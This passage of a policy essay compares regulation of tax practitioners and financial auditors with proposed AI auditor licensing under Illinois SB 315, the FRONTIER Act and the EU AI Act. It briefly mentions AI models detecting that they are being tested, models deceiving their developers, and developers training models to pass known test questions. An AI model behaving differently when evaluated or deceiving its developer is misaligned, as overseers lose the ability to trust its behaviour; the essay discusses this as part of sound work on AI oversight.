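Because the company is listed, an attorney who represents it before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, must also report evidence of a material breach of securities law to senior officers. If they do not respond properly, the attorney must report it to the board or one of its committees. SEC rules allow the attorney to tell the SEC as well in some circumstances, but do not require it.

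### The financial auditor

A financial auditor may have to involve the government. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, in the U.S. Code, sets out what an audit firm must do if it finds signs that a listed company has broken the law:

1. The firm works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines.
2. It informs management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
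3. It reports its conclusions directly to the board if three conditions hold. The act must have a material effect on the accounts, the company must have failed to take timely and appropriate action, and that failure must be serious enough to justify resigning or departing from the standard audit report.
4. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and give the firm a copy of the notice. If the copy does not arrive, the firm must send its own report to the SEC within another business day.

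The firm may resign at the last stage, but it must still send the report. Private parties cannot sue it over the findings it sends to the SEC under this procedure, and the SEC can fine it if it wilfully fails to send them.

In the example, the auditor would probably have to use this procedure if the false credit was large enough to distort the accounts. The definition of an illegal act covers any act or omission that violates a law, even without an intention to cheat.

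News of the cancelled safety tests is less likely to reach the SEC. The developer broke Illinois law by ignoring its own framework, but the maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation would hardly affect the accounts of such a large company. The auditor would still have to tell management and make sure the audit committee knew. Section 10A mainly protects investors, so an auditor could follow it fully without the public knowing that the model was untested.

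Auditors seldom reach the last stage. The SEC receives fewer than ten of these reports a year, according to its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025). The number may be low because boards usually give in before they have to notify the government, which would mean that the threat works. It may also be low because auditors avoid concluding that all three conditions hold. Outsiders cannot easily check either explanation because the SEC treats the reports as investigative records.

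### The Illinois auditor

An auditor hired under Illinois's SB 315 would have no reason to examine the tax credit. But the cancelled tests are central to the audit, and the auditor would have to report them as a material deviation.

The auditor gives that report to the developer. If the executives still refuse to run the tests, the text published by the Illinois General Assembly imposes no further duty on the auditor, and it contains no equivalent of the notice to the SEC.

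The public may still learn of the finding from the redacted copy that the developer must publish. The developer could not lawfully remove the finding just to avoid embarrassment, but it might argue that any description of the missing tests would expose a trade secret or help someone build a weapon.

An auditor who warned the state directly would take a legal risk, because the developer may impose confidentiality requirements to protect secrets and security, and the audit provisions make no exception for warnings to officials. The Act creates a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries after the developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not a developer's failure to run a test.

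The auditor could resign, but the Act does not require anyone to tell the state why. A second auditor might then start without knowing what the first one found.

Other proposals would share the findings more widely. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would report to the government as well as the developer. Anthropic's policy framework would require evaluators to protect confidential details, such as a model's architecture, but would generally leave them free to publish their concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review.

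### The "public watchdog"

The clearest American statement of whom an auditor serves comes from a tax dispute, *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). The Supreme Court had to decide whether the IRS could read a financial auditor's working papers.

The accounting firm Arthur Young audited the oil company Amerada Hess. To check whether Amerada had set aside enough money for taxes it might later owe, the auditors wrote papers that identified the doubtful positions on its tax returns. While examining Amerada's taxes for 1972 to 1974, the IRS found $7,830 of questionable payments and opened a criminal investigation. It demanded all the auditors' files on the company, and Amerada told the auditors not to comply.

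An appeals court created a protection for the papers. It reasoned that companies would be less frank with their auditors if the IRS could read what the auditors wrote, which would make published accounts less reliable. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this protection.

The Court contrasted auditors with attorneys. An attorney is a confidential adviser and advocate who must present the client's case in the best light. An independent auditor who certifies a company's accounts "assumes a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client" and owes ultimate allegiance to the company's creditors, its shareholders and the investing public. The Court called this a "public watchdog" function and held that it requires total independence from the client.

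The Court also answered the concern about frankness. It reasoned that an auditor cannot give a clean opinion if management withholds information, and that responsible managers would not risk losing that opinion to protect a doubtful tax position. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in a later case, *Textron Inc. v. United States*, explains that a company needs a clean opinion to meet the SEC's filing requirements and to keep its securities listed on an exchange.

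The same answer works less well for AI audits in Illinois. A developer must obtain an audit, but it can release a model even if the audit is unfavourable. If it withheld its test records, the auditor could report the refusal, and the Attorney General might argue that the required audit had never taken place. But the penalty would worry a large developer much less than losing its stock exchange listing would.

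The ruling does not automatically make AI auditors public watchdogs either. The Court was deciding what the IRS could demand, and it applied that description to accountants who certify public accounts. An Illinois auditor has a similar role, because outsiders will rely on the signed report. But the Act does not specify who the auditor owes a duty to, and courts are unlikely to consider the question before the audits begin in 2028.

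### The privilege for tax advice

Confidentiality stops a professional from volunteering information, while privilege lets a client refuse to reveal a communication even when a court or government agency asks for it. In *Arthur Young*, the Supreme Court repeated that federal law recognised no privilege between accountants and their clients.

Congress created a limited confidentiality privilege for tax advice in 1998. Section 7525 of the tax code, *Confidentiality privileges relating to taxpayer communications*, covers advice from anyone with federal authority to practise before the IRS, including CPAs and enrolled agents. It protects a communication only if the same communication with an attorney would have been privileged.

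The client can use this privilege only in noncriminal tax matters before the IRS or in federal court cases that the United States brings or defends. It does not apply to written communications that promote tax shelters. The Tax Adviser's *The Sec. 7525 privilege relating to taxpayer communications* (2018) adds that the privilege does not cover communications about preparing a return, because the client intends to pass that information on.

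In the example, an enrolled agent might advise the company by letter that the credit was wrong. Under section 7525, the company could probably withhold the letter in an ordinary IRS examination, but not in a criminal investigation, an SEC case or a lawsuit by the Illinois Attorney General. Even attorney-client privilege protects only communications, not the underlying facts, so the company could not refuse to disclose whether it ran the tests just because it had discussed them with its attorney.

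Privilege suits an adviser's work because clients get better advice if they can describe their problems openly. It is much harder to justify for an auditor, whose findings are meant to inform people other than the client.

### An AI audit commissioned through an attorney

A developer might seek this protection by having its attorney hire an AI auditor. A federal appeals court held in 1961 that attorney privilege can cover an accountant who helps the attorney understand a client's affairs. The developer could argue that its attorney likewise needed a technical expert to advise on whether the developer had followed the law. Interviews with its engineers might also be privileged. As The Tax Adviser recounts, the Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that a company's privilege can cover what employees at any level tell its attorneys to obtain legal advice.

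Private audits of this kind can be useful. A developer may look harder for failures if people suing it cannot read the results, and it may fix those failures before releasing a model. But the developer controls what happens to the findings. An auditor who discovered the cancelled tests would tell the attorney, and the developer could keep the report secret. The developer would have a weaker claim to secrecy if it later cited the audit in its own defence, because courts do not let a party rely on privileged advice while hiding the details.

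The official Illinois audit is different because the developer has to publish the report. Courts have refused to treat tax communications as privileged when the client meant to pass them on to third parties, so hiring the auditor through an attorney probably would not make the final report privileged. But it could give the developer an argument for withholding drafts and correspondence, which might be the only evidence that the attorney had persuaded the auditor to soften a finding.

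Privilege could also limit what an auditor gets to read. According to The Tax Adviser, courts have consistently found that clients lose the privilege when they share privileged information with an independent auditor, even if the auditor promises to keep it confidential. If the developer's attorney had written a memo about the cancelled tests and the developer gave it to its AI auditor, the developer might later have to give it to people suing the company. A separate protection for documents prepared for litigation is harder to lose but would not cover all legal advice.

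The IRS reduced this problem for financial audits in 2010 by announcing that it would not treat privilege as lost merely because a taxpayer had given a document to the auditor of its financial statements. The audit provisions in the Illinois Act give the auditor broad access to materials but do not mention privilege. The Act exempts the auditor's working papers from public records requests if the state obtains them, but that exemption would not stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its own documents in a lawsuit.

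Legislators could address both problems by providing that a developer does not lose privilege by showing a document to a required auditor, and that the audit itself is never privileged. Developers would then have less reason to withhold legal advice from auditors, and could not keep the audit secret by arranging it through an attorney.

### Representing and verifying

A representation right lets a tax practitioner argue, answer questions and negotiate for a client before the IRS. AI auditors have no equivalent, and using one would damage their work. If the Illinois Attorney General asked why a developer had cancelled its tests, an auditor who defended the decision would be acting for the company they were supposed to judge. They would also have a reason to play down the cancellation in their next report, because harsh criticism would contradict their defence.

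Financial audit law tries to separate the two roles. Section 10A forbids an auditor to perform management functions or provide legal and several other services for a listed company it is auditing. The lead partner must leave the audit after five consecutive years. Independent directors on the audit committee must hire, pay and oversee the auditor, so the executives do not choose who examines them. SB 315 does not require a comparable committee, so the executives who cancelled the tests could also choose the auditor.

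The separation is incomplete even for financial auditors. A firm may do tax work for a company it audits if the audit committee approves in advance. But the SEC warned in 2003 that an accountant would lose independence by representing an audit client in tax court.

Attorneys sometimes verify things too. Langenbucher counts securities attorneys who write opinions on companies' disclosures among the professionals scholars have called gatekeepers, though some scholars have criticised that use of the term. Readers of such an opinion have to remember that the attorney also owes loyalty to the client.

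### Authorised representatives in the European Union

The nearest parallel to tax representation in AI law is the authorised representative under Article 22 of the EU AI Act. A provider based outside the EU must appoint one in writing before it makes a high-risk AI system available there. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the required documents and carried out the right assessment procedure. It keeps the documents for ten years and gives them to the authorities on request. The authorities may deal with the representative as well as the provider, or instead of the provider.

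An authorised representative under the AI Act does some similar work to a tax practitioner, but has very different duties on discovering a breach. If it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate. It must also immediately inform the market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules for products on sale, and any notified body involved, and give its reasons.

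Article 22 applies from the same postponed dates as the other high-risk requirements. Article 54 has imposed similar duties on representatives for general-purpose models since August 2025. These representatives report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so the cancelled tests in the example could break European law. If the developer had an authorised representative who knew about the cancellations, that person would have to resign and tell the AI Office why. The developer's own representative would therefore have a stronger duty to report than an independent auditor in Illinois.

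The AI Act shows that a law can let someone act for a company without letting them keep its violations secret. But the representative is not a substitute for an auditor. Representatives check that documents exist, and might never learn that a test record was false. The Act does not require them to be independent of the provider or to pass a test of competence.

### Human overseers

Human overseers face a more obvious conflict, because the organisation they check usually pays their salary. Suppose a hospital employee notices that a diagnostic system often misses tumours. The employee would normally tell a manager. If the hospital has reason to believe the system endangers patients, Article 26 of the AI Act requires it to stop using the system and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. This duty falls on the hospital, so Article 26 does not require the employee to do anything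 more if the manager does nothing.

The employee may have a right to do so, because Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report infringements. Illinois also protects some employees. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May 2026 version of the bill, barred frontier developers from preventing employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents from telling the state about a violation, or punishing them for it. It also required large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share complaints every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the complaint accused. The final law also includes whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper.

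Under those terms, a safety engineer on the developer's staff could tell the Attorney General about the cancelled tests, even if their contract forbade it. The outside auditor seems to have no such protection, because they are not the developer's employee. Even the engineer still depends on the developer for promotion and pay, and may find it hard to prove that a later dismissal was a punishment. The Illinois protection also applies only at frontier developers, so it would not help someone overseeing a loan-scoring system at a bank.

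Tax licensing may be a better model for overseers than for auditors, because overseers, like some tax advisers, work for an organisation but need grounds to refuse some of its orders. An enrolled agent who represents their own employer before the IRS must still follow Circular 230, and can lose the credential for breaking it. The agent can therefore tell the employer that following an improper instruction could lose them their right to practise. An overseer has no comparable outside rule to cite.

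### How far duties to the tax system go

Supporters of the tax model can reply that advisers also serve the public. In *Arthur Young*, the Supreme Court noted that the federal tax system relies on taxpayers to assess and report their own taxes, which requires them to be honest with the authorities. Circular 230 helps protect that system by barring the adviser in the example from signing another return with the false credit, misleading the IRS or obstructing its requests for records, even if the client insists.

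Whether a CPA serves the client or the public depends on the rules for each kind of work, not on the licence. A CPA who prepares an AI developer's tax return may have to keep quiet about an error, but a CPA who audits the developer's accounts may have to report that error to the SEC. A state accountancy board can discipline both of them.

This is a good defence of licensing as a way to admit and remove auditors, but it does not justify giving them a tax adviser's duties. Circular 230 mostly limits what advisers may do for a client, so the adviser in the example could obey every rule without the government ever learning about the false credit. If an AI auditor had only the same duties, the public might never learn about the untested model.

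Section 10A is a better starting point for an auditor's duties, because it requires the auditor to go to the board and then, if necessary, to the government. For AI audits, though, the duty to report would have to depend on the danger a failure creates, since a missed safety test may have little effect on a company's accounts. The law would also have to protect auditors from lawsuits over honest reports and override any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from warning officials. Developers might respond by telling auditors less, as the appeals court in *Arthur Young* feared, so legislators would need to make the penalty for withholding records large enough for a big developer to notice.

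## Whether there is a settled body of knowledge to examine

Stronger duties to report will not help if the auditor cannot recognise a problem. A licence is meant to show that its holder can recognise one, and the IRS checks this for enrolled agents mainly by examination. An examination for AI auditors would need questions whose answers experts agree on. Such questions exist for some of the work, but not for the hardest part.

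### The enrolled agent examination

Part 1 of the enrolled agent examination covers individual taxpayers, part 2 covers businesses, and part 3 covers representation, practices and procedures. According to the IRS's *Enrolled agents* page, each part in 2026 lasts three and a half hours and has 100 closed-book questions. Of these, 85 count towards the result, and the other 15 are new questions the IRS is trying out before scoring anyone on them. Candidates can also find out in advance what they need to know. The *Enrolled Agent Special Enrollment Examination Candidate Information Bulletin* (2020), from Prometric, which then ran the test, listed the topics and the number of questions on each.

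A panel of enrolled agents and IRS representatives set the pass mark at the level of someone who meets the minimum qualifications for the job. People who fail receive a score that shows how close they came, but those who pass receive none, because the IRS treats a pass as evidence that they are qualified, "not how qualified".

Most of the questions have agreed answers because Congress, the Treasury and the courts have supplied them. For example, a taxpayer in the United States generally has 90 days to petition the Tax Court after the IRS mails a notice of deficiency, a formal claim that more tax is due. Even an expert who thinks 90 days is too short would agree that it is the rule.

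The IRS also tests candidates on the law as it stood on a fixed date, which is 31 December 2025 for the current round. Candidates must ignore later statutes and court decisions, so someone who takes the test in February 2027 will answer under the law as it stood 14 months earlier. This does little harm because most tax rules carry over from one year to the next, and continuing education covers the changes. According to the IRS's *Enrolled agent news*, the agency verifies an agent's continuing education hours before it renews the enrolment. Agents who have not had a full three-year cycle need two hours for each month since they enrolled.

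Parts of tax law are unclear, but an examiner can still ask candidates how to handle them. Advisers who disagree about whether a deduction has substantial authority should still agree on when the law requires such authority.

### How tax preparers handle unclear rules

A professional who knows how to handle an unclear rule will not necessarily interpret it strictly. In *Expert Intermediaries and Legal Compliance*, Klepper, Mazur and Nagin (1991) studied how paid preparers affect compliance with tax law, using IRS tabulations of noncompliance on each line of a tax return. According to *Tax Compliance*, a research review by Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein, they found that preparers tended to increase compliance on clearly defined lines, such as wages and salaries, and to reduce it on ambiguous ones, such as employee business expenses. Klepper, Mazur and Nagin suggest that clients would pay for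 this because a preparer who can point to an ambiguity in the law may reduce the penalty if the IRS later rejects the client's position.

An earlier paper, Klepper and Nagin (1989), reached a similar result and shows how researchers can measure ambiguity. *Can Tax Agents Support Tax Compliance in Low-Income Countries?* (Occhiali and Kalyango, 2021) describes the method. Klepper and Nagin used summary data on about 50,000 individual returns from 1982, which the IRS had audited to measure compliance. They built an ambiguity index for each line of the return, combining the number of related revenue rulings, in which the IRS explains how the law applies to particular facts, with how much the line depended on putting a money value on something, such as a donated painting. They then compared the tax that people had reported voluntarily with the tax that auditors thought they owed.

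These findings have two weaknesses. On an ambiguous line, "noncompliance" means that an IRS auditor disagreed with the taxpayer, and the auditor may have been wrong. Taxpayers also choose whether to hire a preparer, so people who already wanted to take aggressive positions may have been more likely to hire one. In 1993, Erard addressed the second problem by analyzing about 14,000 returns from 1979 with a statistical model that allowed for this choice. *Tax Compliance*, a review that Erard co-wrote, reports that returns prepared by attorneys or CPAs still showed more noncompliance.

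The professional's role may be part of the explanation. Johnson (1993), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Effects of Advocacy on Preparers' Evaluations*, gave 109 tax professionals evidence on an ambiguous point of law. The results supported the view that acting as a client's advocate contributes to seeking confirmation when weighing court decisions. The effect might be weaker for AI auditors, who are not supposed to be advocates, but an auditor chosen and paid by the developer still has a reason to prefer the lenient reading.

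Many AI audit standards are open to interpretation, more like the tax rules on employee business expenses than those on wages. An Illinois auditor, for example, must decide whether a developer "substantially complied" and whether a deviation was "material". This is a problem for any examination, because an examiner can check that candidates know these terms and can identify the arguments on each side, but not which side they will favour when a client is paying. Someone who understands an ambiguous standard well may be better at defending a generous interpretation of it.

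Clearer rules would help more than a harder examination. In their 1989 paper, Klepper and Nagin also studied a 1984 campaign in Pennsylvania to get more people to pay estimated tax, which they owe in instalments during the year. The results suggested that preparers passed the state's priorities on to their clients. An AI regulator could likewise settle some unclear questions by publishing rulings on common disputes, and auditors would have a reason to apply them. In *Probabilistic Compliance*, Raskolnikov reaches the related theoretical conclusion that reducing legal uncertainty tends to lead people to take more compliant positions.

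But clear standards can be easier to exploit. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Strategic Vagueness Helps Gatekeepers Offer Guidance Without Being Gamed* (2025) describes a theoretical model of an expert who can veto a decision but cannot dictate it. If the expert reveals too much about the standard, the other side may learn to satisfy it without behaving any better. A developer that knew the exact questions in a safety test could train its model to pass. A regulator could therefore publish what an audit report must contain but keep the test questions secret.

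### Methods for evaluating AI in 2026

AI auditors already share some methods. Groves and colleagues distinguish a technical audit, which examines a system's inputs and outputs for problems such as inaccuracy or bias, from a compliance audit, which checks whether an organisation has followed required processes. Evaluators may also use red teaming, deliberately attacking a system to find harmful outputs.

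Much of the compliance work uses ordinary audit techniques. The *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) from BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms and trains auditors, lists inspecting documents, watching people work, asking questions, confirming facts with others, looking for unusual patterns in data, and repeating calculations or procedures. For technical testing, the handbook teaches auditors to compare the situations a test covered with those in which people will use the system. If a company tested hiring software only on applications from graduates, the results would be weak evidence of how the software treats other applicants.

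There is less agreement on how to examine the most advanced models. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. One reason is that a model, unlike a tax return, can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, therefore wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not appear to recognise a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research lab Transluce, is not convinced by random sampling of ordinary conversations because it does not reveal new problems before they occur. Both concerns are reasonable, since artificial tests may not show normal behaviour and ordinary use may not include a rare but dangerous request.

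Experts also disagree about access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings. The company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding only because it was unfavourable.

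Chiodo told Krywko that auditors might need a model's weights, internal evaluations, red-teaming records and incident reports. He thinks even a million documents would be useless unless auditors can speak to the staff. But he worries that auditors with a desk in the office would make friends there and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, shares that concern. An examiner could test whether candidates recognise this conflict, but the profession has not settled how much contact with staff is too much.

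Tests also go out of date, and Krywko's article describes models as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Once nearly all models pass a test, an auditor can learn little from it about how they differ. A test can also mislead if its questions are in the training data, because a model may then reproduce an answer without having the ability the test was meant to measure. A syllabus built on particular tests could therefore be obsolete before the first candidates qualified. The 14-month delay that the IRS can tolerate in tax would be much harder to accept in AI auditing.

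The BABL AI handbook offers a partial solution, which is to focus its courses, where possible, on general frameworks that help auditors absorb new knowledge. Knowing how to judge evidence, choose a sample or estimate uncertainty will remain useful after a particular test is no longer used. An examination could cover these skills, but a candidate who had mastered them might still know too little about the latest models.

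People in the field broadly agree on which subjects an AI auditor should know. The practitioners and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted auditors to have technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each an auditor needs and how to apply these skills in practice. This is enough agreement to list the topics for an examination, but an examination also needs agreed answers and a pass mark.

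### Following a framework and judging the remaining risk

Whether an examination is possible depends on the task. The safety framework in the earlier example requires a senior officer's written approval to release any model with a high score on a biological weapons test. Suppose five models scored that high, but the files contain only four approvals. An examiner could ask candidates what to do next, because competent auditors would give similar answers. They would ask the officer, search the records for the missing approval, and check whether any others are missing. If the developer released the fifth model without approval, the report should describe the deviation.

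Checking records of what happened against the requirements in a framework, as an auditor would, resembles tax compliance work. Examiners could write exam questions on this today, using invented frameworks and records, and the answers would not become outdated when a new model appeared. The questions would work less well for frameworks with vague promises, such as one to test models "thoroughly".

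Now suppose the developer kept every promise and the model scored just below the level that requires approval. The auditor must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The testers spent two weeks trying to get dangerous help from the model, but a determined attacker might spend a year. The answer depends partly on how well the test predicts what that attacker could achieve, which evaluators have not settled. It also depends on how much danger the public should accept in return for the model's benefits, and technical skill gives an auditor no special authority on that.

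Legislators could settle the second issue by setting a limit, such as a maximum probability of a catastrophe in a year, but the auditor would still have to estimate that probability. Other licensed professions also make uncertain judgements, but they can usually learn from results. Doctors can study what happened to earlier patients, and a court may eventually decide whether a tax adviser's reading of the law was correct. AI auditors have few comparable outcomes to learn from. If no disaster follows a release, the auditor may have judged the risk correctly or been lucky.

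An examination could still exclude people who reason badly about risk. A candidate should lose marks for concluding that a model lacks an ability because one test failed to reveal it. Candidates could also criticise a flawed safety report and earn credit for each serious flaw they found. These questions would test whether someone can avoid known mistakes, but not whether their judgement about a new model is likely to be right.

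Current American rules and proposals fit this distinction awkwardly. Illinois mainly requires the work that is easier to examine people on, but does not license auditors. The FRONTIER Act would license organisations to judge the remaining risk, which is harder to examine people on, but officials would review each applicant's tests and methods instead of setting an exam for individual auditors. This suits an unsettled field better, because applicants can defend different approaches, but officials would still need some basis for deciding which approaches are adequate.

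### What existing certificates test

Several organisations already examine individuals on AI auditing or governance. ISACA, a professional association for information technology auditors, offers the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certificate. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* divides the test into governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. Candidates must be able to evaluate a company's policies, suppliers, controls on access to AI systems and response to incidents. The operations section includes testing techniques, but the outline does not mention catastrophic risk or tests for dangerous abilities. Part of the syllabus covers using AI to perform audits, which is a different skill from auditing AI.

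When ISACA launched the certificate, it accepted only people who already held its own certificate in information systems auditing, the Institute of Internal Auditors' certificate, or a CPA licence. It has since updated these conditions. The original conditions added knowledge of AI to an existing audit qualification, so they would have excluded a model evaluator without one.

The IAPP, an association that began with privacy professionals, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate, which is for governing AI, not specifically for auditing it. The association publishes the body of knowledge that the exam covers, and its *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of preparation, though the time needed varies with experience. According to its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*, the IAPP typically replaces or revises about 10–15% of each version of its exams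 every year. That may be enough to keep up with laws and management practices, but methods for testing frontier models can change faster.

BABL AI's certification goes further into audit practice. Candidates take five courses of about a week each, complete a project and then pass an examination based on case studies. In the sample case, software compares job applications with job descriptions and ranks the applicants. Most of the examination is non-technical, and candidates receive any equations they need. The courses cover bias, statistics and how to test a system with unusual or hostile inputs, but their listed competencies do not include judging catastrophic risk.

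The closest match to the enrolled agent examination comes from ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria and certifies auditors. Its auditor certificates cover particular sets of rules, such as data protection law or New York City's law on hiring tools. The data protection course covers every criterion in the audit scheme and teaches what counts as compliance. ForHumanity can set questions with agreed answers because it has written the criteria in detail. The certificate shows that someone knows those criteria, but it doesn't show whether the criteria are good enough.

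| Credential | Examination | Subject matter | Closest AI audit task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enrolled agent** (IRS) | Three parts of 100 questions | Federal tax law and procedure | None; shown for comparison |
| **AAIA** (ISACA) | 90 questions | Governance and risk 33%, AI operations 46%, auditing tools and techniques 21% | Checking a company's controls |
| **AIGP** (IAPP) | Test on a published body of knowledge | AI governance | Understanding a company's governance |
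| **Certified AI & Algorithm Auditor** (BABL AI) | About 40 questions on case studies, plus a project | Machine learning, risk assessment, governance, statistics and audit methods | Checking controls and test evidence |
| **ForHumanity Certified Auditor** (ForHumanity) | Series of examinations | Detailed criteria for a particular set of rules | Checking compliance with those rules |

A state could use parts of these syllabuses to examine people who check safety frameworks. The separate tracks that Groves and colleagues propose would let it examine legal and audit skills now and add technical subjects as agreement grew. However, BABL AI designed its programme to prepare people for entry-level work, and warns that the training does not cover everything an auditor needs to work without supervision from a more experienced auditor at a firm with a mature quality management system. A state that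 licensed lead auditors would therefore need evidence of practical experience as well as a pass, and someone would have to judge the quality of that experience.

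## Whether licensing raises the quality of the work

An examination tests what candidates know, but the public also needs to know whether those who pass do better work. Nobody can check this for AI auditors yet, because the licences American legislators have proposed do not exist. Tax preparation offers some evidence, because only a few American states restrict who may prepare returns for pay, and a return usually has a right answer to check the work against.

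### Undercover visits to tax preparers

In early 2014, investigators from Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as taxpayers at 19 offices of commercial tax preparers in a large metropolitan area of a state that did not regulate preparers. They picked the offices at random from chains with at least 10 locations. McTigue (2014) reported the results to a Senate committee in *Paid Tax Return Preparers*.

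The investigators used two stories. In 10 visits, a waitress who was a single mother had cash tips missing from her employer's form, and one of her two children did not live with her. In the other nine, a mechanic and his wife had earned money on the side. GAO had worked out the correct refunds beforehand with help from tax experts, including the congressional Joint Committee on Taxation. The waitress was due $3,804 and the couple $2,351.

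Only two of the 19 preparers calculated the right refund, so the often repeated figure of 17 wrong answers is accurate, but the errors varied greatly in size. Four preparers were within $52 of the correct amount, while 11 overstated the refund by at least $654. The three largest overstatements, all for the waitress, were $3,718 each. Sixteen of the 17 errors favoured the client.

Some of these mistakes look like ignorance of the rules. In three of the 10 waitress visits, the preparer claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, for the child who lived elsewhere. One preparer told the investigator that she did not need to report tips missing from her employer's form. A licensing examination might have screened out preparers who believed that.

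It would have done less about the most common error, leaving out income from tips or side jobs, which twelve preparers did. Two of them showed the mechanic his refund with and without the side income and then left the income out, so they evidently understood its effect on the tax. Three preparers also used an identification number that belonged to someone else, and a fourth used a fake one, although the law already required them to register for their own.

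GAO's 19 visits to tax preparation chains show that unregulated preparers can do poor work, but not that licensed ones do better. GAO visited no law firms, accounting firms or independent tax offices, so it had no licensed group to compare with the chains. It also warned that the visits could not represent the whole industry.

The IRS audits a random sample of returns to estimate how often taxpayers make errors. McTigue reported that for 2006 to 2009, an estimated 60% of returns from paid preparers contained an error that changed the tax due or the refund, compared with 50% of those that taxpayers prepared themselves. This is weak evidence about the effect of licensing, because people with complicated affairs are more likely to pay for help, and a preparer may have copied a client's mistake. The figure for paid preparers also combines attorneys, CPAs and enrolled agents with people who had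 no credential.

### Oregon and California

The best evidence on licensing comes from Oregon, which has regulated tax preparers since the 1970s. GAO's *Tax Preparers* (2008) compared the accuracy of federal returns from Oregon with that of returns from California and the rest of the country.

Oregon required licensed tax preparers to complete 80 hours of training and pass a state exam, which had a 54% pass rate. They also needed 30 hours of further education a year and had to work under a CPA, an attorney or a licensed tax consultant. Consultants needed work experience and had to pass a harder exam, which had a 30% pass rate. California required registration, 60 hours of training and a bond from which wronged clients could claim money, but no state exam. Both states exempted attorneys and CPAs.

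GAO used the IRS's nationwide random sample of about 47,000 returns for 2001. It counted a return as accurate if auditors changed the tax by less than $100.

| | Oregon | California | Rest of the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State rules for preparers** | Training, examination and supervision | Training, bond and registration | Generally none |
| **Accurate returns from paid preparers** | 67% | 49% | 59% |
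| **Accurate returns prepared by taxpayers** | 75% | 63% | 71% |
| **Odds that a paid preparer's return was accurate, after adjustment** | 72% higher | 22% lower | Baseline |

The last row adjusts for differences such as income, the complexity of the return and whether the taxpayer claimed the earned income tax credit. It uses odds, the number of accurate returns for each inaccurate one, so odds that are 72% higher do not mean that 72% more of the returns were accurate. Before the adjustment, paid preparers in Oregon produced about 2.0 accurate returns for each inaccurate one, compared with about 1.5 in the rest of the country.

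The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 181%, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no advantage to a very large one. The IRS did not design its sample to compare states.

Oregon's licence may not explain the whole difference. Oregonians who prepared their own returns had 29% higher odds of accuracy than people who did so elsewhere. That result was not statistically significant, but it leaves open the possibility that Oregonians simply file more careful returns. Paid preparers in seven other states, including Iowa, Ohio and Pennsylvania, were also significantly more accurate than the national average, though those states had no licensing system like Oregon's. GAO could not tell whether Oregon's paid returns were more likely to come from attorneys or CPAs. It also had no data from before the licence, so it could not tell whether accuracy had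 improved when the rules began.

California's paid preparers did worse than those in the rest of the country, which is a reason not to rely on training and registration alone. But they might have done even worse without the rules. GAO could not separate the effect of Oregon's examination from that of the state's other requirements, such as supervision.

The possible gain from licensing was large compared with its cost. Auditors added about $250 less tax to the average Oregon return than to similar returns elsewhere, a difference of more than $390 million a year across 1.56 million taxpayers. GAO put the cost of the Oregon system at about $6 million in 2007, including the time preparers spent on education. It calculated that if licensing accounted for only about 6% of the $390 million, the system would match the IRS's usual return on enforcement spending.

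That calculation is favourable to licensing, because the $390 million covers all returns, including those taxpayers prepared themselves. The cost estimate also leaves out any increase in the price of tax help, which critics of occupational licensing often warn about and GAO had no data to test. GAO did find that 49% of Oregon taxpayers used a paid preparer, compared with 58% nationally, and that one chain had struggled to open a rural office because it could not find a consultant to supervise it.

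GAO therefore advised that if Congress believed licensing explained even a modest part of Oregon's accuracy, it should consider a similar national system and should require the IRS to measure whether the system worked.

### The IRS scheme and *Loving*

The IRS tried to create a national licensing system without waiting for Congress. After a review found problems in the industry, it issued rules in 2011 requiring paid tax preparers who weren't attorneys, CPAs or enrolled agents to pass an exam, pay an annual fee and complete 15 hours of education a year. The IRS expected the rules to cover 600,000 to 700,000 people. It opened the exam in November 2011 and gave preparers until the end of 2013 to pass.

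Three independent preparers sued in March 2012. A district court blocked the scheme in January 2013, before the deadline, and a federal appeals court agreed in February 2014.

The IRS had relied on an 1884 statute that lets the Treasury regulate "the practice of representatives of persons" before it. In *Sabina Loving, et al v. IRS, et al*, Kavanaugh (2014) wrote for the appeals court that preparing a return is not representation. A representative has authority to act for someone else and bind them, and needs a formal power of attorney to represent a taxpayer before the IRS. A preparer only helps fill in a form, which the taxpayer must ordinarily still sign.

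The court also did not think that preparers "practice" before the Treasury. The word usually means taking part in an investigation, hearing or similar proceeding, and the statute mentions competence in helping people present "their cases". A taxpayer who has just filed a return has no dispute with the IRS, so has no case to present.

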